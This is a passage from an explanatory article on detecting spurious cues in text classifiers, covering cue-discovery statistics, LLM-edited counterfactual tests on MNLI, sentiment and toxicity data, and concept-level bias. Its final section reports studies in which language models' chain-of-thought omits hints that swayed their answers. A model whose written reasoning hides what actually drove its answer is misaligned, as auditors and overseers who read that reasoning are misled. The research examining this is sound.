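Step 3 compares the label's odds with and without the cue. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentence pairs contain a negation. Of those, 60 are contradictions, compared with 280 of the other 900. The odds ratio is (60/40) / (280/620), or about 3.3. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of counts at least this lopsided if the cue and the label were unrelated.

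With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, and about 26 of them could fall below 0.05 by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / 516

and accepts the first k results. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to about 5%. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it tries to avoid even one.

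They run this test on 70% of the examples, repeat it on the other 30%, and keep a rule only if its association with the label is significant and has an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. They then rank the remaining rules by strength, frequency and precision, and keep the top ten. The held-out part contains only 1,500 examples, so a name that occurs in one review in a thousand would appear in only one or two of them and could not pass. The procedure is therefore poorly suited to finding a rare name like "Spielberg".

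For a contradiction cue, step 4 uses only pairs that contain the cue but are not contradictions. If a classifier labels 20% of these pairs as contradictions, but only 8% of comparable pairs without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. All ten MNLI rules passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the cue, since pairs with the cue may be harder for some other reason.

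### Measuring the effect of an edit

GPT-4o must remove the cue from a text with as small a change as possible, without changing the text's correct label. A program then checks that the rule for the cue is false for the edited text, and Qwen3-32B labels that text without the intended label in its input. If the rule is still true or the labels differ, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

For each accepted edit, the shift is

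Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that the cue is tied to. Here are five invented pairs for negation, all of them contradictions both before and after the edit.

| Pair | p(contradiction), original | p(contradiction), edited | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
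| 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.79 | −0.06 |

The average shift is −0.11. Removing the negation lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label by an average of 11 percentage points, even though that label is still correct.

Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the average shift is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01. The t statistic divides the average by its standard error. The five shifts have a standard deviation of 0.108, so t is −0.11 / (0.108/√5), or about −2.3, and the p-value is about 0.09. Five pairs are too few to meet the p-value threshold with this average and spread. With 50 pairs and the same average and spread, t would be about −7.2, and the p-value would be far below 0.01.

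### The ten cues in MNLI

The table describes each rule according to its code. The shifts seem to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's shifts were under three points for the three cues that only BERT used. The last two columns show whether each cue passed the test.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Shift, points | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
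| Shared words exceed 50% of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis has one of 21 negation words | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
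| Premise has "there", "was", "is" or "are"; hypothesis has "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| Premise has "and", "but" or "however"; hypothesis has "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
| Both sentences have a word like "all" or "never", negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| Premise has "always", "all" or "every"; hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

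Many of the ten rules are versions of the same few shortcuts. Three measure word overlap, and six concern negation or absolute words, so the nine confirmed for BERT amount to roughly three known cues. The procedure found these cues without hints, which is still good evidence that it works.

The code also shows where a name is misleading. The paper calls the rule with the odds ratio of 5.58 "contradictory absolutes" in the premise and hypothesis, but the rule is true whenever exactly one of the sentences contains one of the four words, even if the other sentence has no absolute word. The paper's introduction also gives 2.86 as the odds ratio for "never", but that figure is for the whole list of 21 negation words.

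The last cue is the one most strongly associated with a label, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it. They are right that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance, but this cue is a weak example because the result leaves open whether BERT uses it. The average shift of −7.4 points is well beyond their threshold and failed only the significance test, which used 27 pairs. They calculate that a test of this size had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect. An 80% chance at their significance level would have required about 120 pairs.

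The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported, because both models received the same edited pairs and RoBERTa's shifts were small as well as non-significant. But RoBERTa used two of the contradiction cues, including the broad list of negation words, so it still relies on the negation shortcut to some extent.

### Why no sentiment word passed

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to BERT classifiers trained on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. All the selected rules were lists of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough texts to test, and none passed the test for being used by BERT. The average shifts were −0.3 and −0.7 points.

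The paper takes this as confirmation that the models have learned to ignore such word-level correlations. The test doesn't show that BERT ignores "excellent", and it's unlikely that it does. The edited review must stay favourable, so GPT-4o has to replace "excellent" with other praise or leave enough praise elsewhere. If "excellent film" becomes "film I would gladly see again", and BERT classifies both as praise, its output barely changes.

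An edit that preserves meaning tests whether a classifier relies on particular wording, but not whether it relies on the meaning, which is unchanged. A sentiment classifier's output should not shift after such an edit, since any expression of praise should count. The same edit is more revealing for negation in sentence pairs, because a contradiction reworded without "not" is still a contradiction and the classifier should still recognise it. To find out whether BERT uses praise at all, an analyst would need a sensitivity test, with edits that turn the praise into criticism.

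The shifts may also have been small because the reviews are long. An IMDB review has 231 tokens on average, and most reviews probably praise or criticise a film in several places. These results come from one training run of one model.

### Identity terms in online comments

CivilComments was a better test of discovery because its eight annotated identities could be used to check the results. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't give the procedure these annotations, but six of its ten rules contained words for identities, and together they covered all eight except male and female. The ten single words with the highest pointwise mutual information with the label were all insults and covered none of the eight.

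Both models passed the test for all ten cues, with shifts between −24 and −67 points. The largest shift was for words like "idiot" and "stupid", which are hardly spurious signs of toxicity. The shifts may also overstate how much the models rely on shortcuts. If GPT-4o removes the name of an ethnic group from a hateful comment, the edited comment may still be toxic but less severe, which would partly justify a lower toxicity score.

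The rules can also define the groups for retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava grouped the comments by label and by whether each rule was true, drew equally many from each group, and retrained only BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that other researchers had achieved with hand-labelled groups. Groups based on the ten single words gave 64.8%, or 68.2% if the words first had to pass the same statistical checks. With another retraining method, the single words did better than the rules, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

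### Cues in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the discovery steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Each example in the benchmark contains a prompt, an answer chosen as better and a rejected answer.

In the part of the data that tests whether an answer stays on topic, answers longer than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was strongly associated with the chosen answer. In the safety part, refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161. For one part of the benchmark, none of the 95 proposed rules passed.

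This experiment did not use a reward model, so it gives no evidence that one relies on these cues. Some of the cues may not be spurious, since refusing to disclose personal information is often the right answer.

### What else an edit changes

An edit that removes a cue always changes something else too, so the shift includes both effects. In the paper's example, the premise states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis says that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis says that the temples "cannot use" the form because the style is "unknown". The program accepts this edit because "cannot" isn't among the 21 negation words, but the sentence is still negated. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", the edit will understate its reliance on negation.

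This edit also made four rules false at once. By default, GPT-4o removes all the selected cues in a text together, and the resulting shift counts as evidence for each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this shift as an upper limit on what each cue contributes, which is reasonable as long as the other cues affect the classifier's output in the same direction. On CivilComments they also removed cues one at a time. One rule, for interjections, then failed for BERT (p = 0.068), although the joint edits had produced a shift of −24 points for it.

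Some edits change the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept it, 45 of 50 on MNLI and 49 of 50 on CivilComments. If even a tenth of the edits to contradictions changed the label, and each lowered the probability by 0.8, these errors alone would shift the average by −8 points, about as much as the shifts in the table for contradiction cues. The five doubtful MNLI edits were milder, for example softening "never" to "rarely". RoBERTa's predictions also hardly changed after the edits for three of the cues, which would be surprising if many of those edits had changed the correct label. For those cues, at least, BERT's shifts are probably real.

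A useful further control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the same texts to the same extent but leave the cue in place. The paper reports no such comparison. If BERT's probability also fell for these texts, part of the shift would come from the rewriting itself. This control would show the effect of rewriting, just as masking random tokens shows the effect of damaged text.

The choice of language model matters less for proposing cues. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the new model proposed nine of the ten original MNLI cues, and eight of the final ten were similar.

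### Cues that no simple rule describes

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their rules cannot cover topic and style. Classifiers can rely heavily on both. Zhou, Tang and colleagues, who planted "honestly" in reviews, also had Llama 2, a language model, rewrite short texts in a formal or casual style so that style correlated with the emotion label. BERT classified 89.1% of the test texts correctly when the correlation was the same as in training, and 30.2% when the researchers reversed it. When the texts imitated Shakespeare or Hemingway instead, reversing the correlation lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 18.7%.

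In another version, each text began with a sentence giving the place where the author wrote it, and the type of place, country or city, correlated with the label. None of the places in the test set had occurred in training, but reversing the correlation still lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 33.7% because BERT had learned to use the type of place. A rule listing the training places would have matched none of the test texts, so an analyst who relied on it would have missed the cue.

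A language model can judge whether a text is formal, but it makes some errors. Ravuru and Srivastava compared a language model's judgements with a program's output on simple surface patterns, where the right answer is certain. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% for patterns that combined two conditions.

### Describing the difference between two groups

If the analyst accepts such errors, a cue can be any statement that a reader could judge. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, developed a method that takes two groups of texts, such as spam and ordinary messages, and describes how they differ. GPT-3, an early large language model, sees five texts from each group and completes the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". After 60 such completions, a second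 model checks each description h on 400 random pairs of texts. The descriptions are ranked by

CA(h) = share of pairs in which h fits the text from group 1 better

A description that fits both groups equally well scores 0.5.

The researchers tested this on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the target class. The best version produced a description with the same or nearly the same meaning as the human one for 76% of the tasks, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 with no extra training and no second model. For contradictions in MNLI, the method produced "contains a negative statement", which is the familiar negation cue.

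The method also corrected a misunderstanding about a dataset that researchers had used to test whether models recognise subjective writing. It produced the descriptions "is a plot summary of a film" for one class and "is a quote from a film review" for the other. The dataset's original paper confirms that its creators collected the texts from these two sources. A classifier could therefore do well by telling plot summaries from reviews.

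In a collection of text messages, the method found that spam has more hyperlinks. Zhong, Snell and colleagues then tested a RoBERTa classifier that was 99% accurate on its usual test data, using ten of their own research messages that contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after they deleted the links. Ten messages are a small sample, but every label changed and the edit altered almost nothing else. The researchers say the second model cannot check for links as reliably as a program can, so a simple rule would have detected them better in this case.

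In a later version, the user also states a goal. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the system see only half of the texts and use the other half to check its descriptions. A description's validity is

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over group A − average of T(h, x) over group B

where T is how certain three crowd workers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. With a goal, the system suggested relevant descriptions 31% more often.

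The goal can rule out the shortcuts an auditor is looking for. In one artificial test, group A consists mostly of English texts about sport and group B mostly of French texts about art. If the goal is to compare topics, "is in English" counts as a wrong answer. But if the groups were the two classes of a topic classifier, an auditor would want to know about the language difference. An auditor should therefore ask for differences unrelated to the label's meaning. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues also stress that their system finds correlations, so a description still needs to be tested on the classifier.

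### Testing a concept instead of a word

In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked whether language models rely on topics such as food in restaurant reviews or music in film reviews. They had ChatGPT label which texts mention each topic and kept only the labels that it gave twice. ChatGPT was right 90.4% of the time on reviews that people had already labeled for mentions of service, close to the 92.9% average agreement among five human annotators.

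They then compared a classifier's accuracy on texts with and without the concept, separately for each label. With two labels, their measure is

Bias = (accuracy with concept − accuracy without), favourable texts
− (accuracy with concept − accuracy without), unfavourable texts

Suppose mentions of music raise accuracy on favourable reviews from 91% to 95% and lower it on unfavourable ones from 92% to 84%. The bias is the difference between these changes, 4 − (−8), or 12 points. A positive value means the classifier tends to label texts containing the concept as favourable.

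DistilBERT trained on ordinary IMDB reviews had a bias of 12.1 points for music. Most of this bias did not show in overall accuracy, because better results on one label offset worse results on the other. Accuracy on balanced sets of reviews with and without music differed by less than three points.

Masking the ten words most closely tied to each concept reduced the average size of the bias only from 4.9 to 4.4 points across eight concepts with a noticeable bias, and the bias grew for two of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues conclude that a concept shortcut is more than a shortcut on a few words, which fits the result for unseen countries and cities. Adding reviews in which ChatGPT had inserted the concept without changing the sentiment lowered the average to 2.7 points.

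The measure compares different texts, so it is weaker evidence that a classifier relies on a cue than an edit to a single text would be. Unfavourable reviews that mention music may praise the score of an otherwise bad film, which would make them harder for any classifier. An analyst could test reliance more directly by measuring how the classifier's output changes when one of the inserted sentences is present, but the sentence has to be neutral. In one example, ChatGPT added a remark about a small café to a complaint about a zoo, and the remark mentions "limited choices", which is itself a mild complaint.

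### Asking the model for its reasons

A large language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain-of-thought, before it answers. If this text always mentioned the cues that affected the answer, an analyst could read it instead of searching for the cues.

A common test adds a cue to the question. In one version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask it again after adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning reflects this. Requiring a switch matters because the reasoning need not mention a hint that had no effect on the answer.

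Searching the reasoning for the hint is a crude check. A model can mention the professor without being influenced, and the paper argues that reasoning can also be faithful without mentioning the hint. But even if the reasoning is faithful in some other sense, the omission is a problem for someone auditing a classifier, because the text doesn't reveal the cue.

Results depend on the model and the type of cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which three models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than ordinary models. But that study used only hints that invite the model to agree with someone else's opinion. *Lie to Me* also reports that a model's reasoning can seem faithful and still omit key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families.

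The results are similar for social biases. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five language models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. At 0.6, the first would account for 36% of the variation in the second, so reading the reasoning would be an unreliable way to find biased decisions.

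*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates both the naming and the testing of suspected cues. A language model proposes concepts that might affect a decision, a program creates versions of the input that differ in each concept, and statistical tests show which concepts change the outcome. The method then discards concepts that appear in the tested model's written reasoning, leaving those that affect its decisions without appearing there. Across three decision tasks and seven models, it recovered known effects of gender and race in hiring and found new ones, including effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and writing formality. Whether formality is a spurious cue depends on the decision, since an employer may reasonably care how an applicant for an editing job writes.
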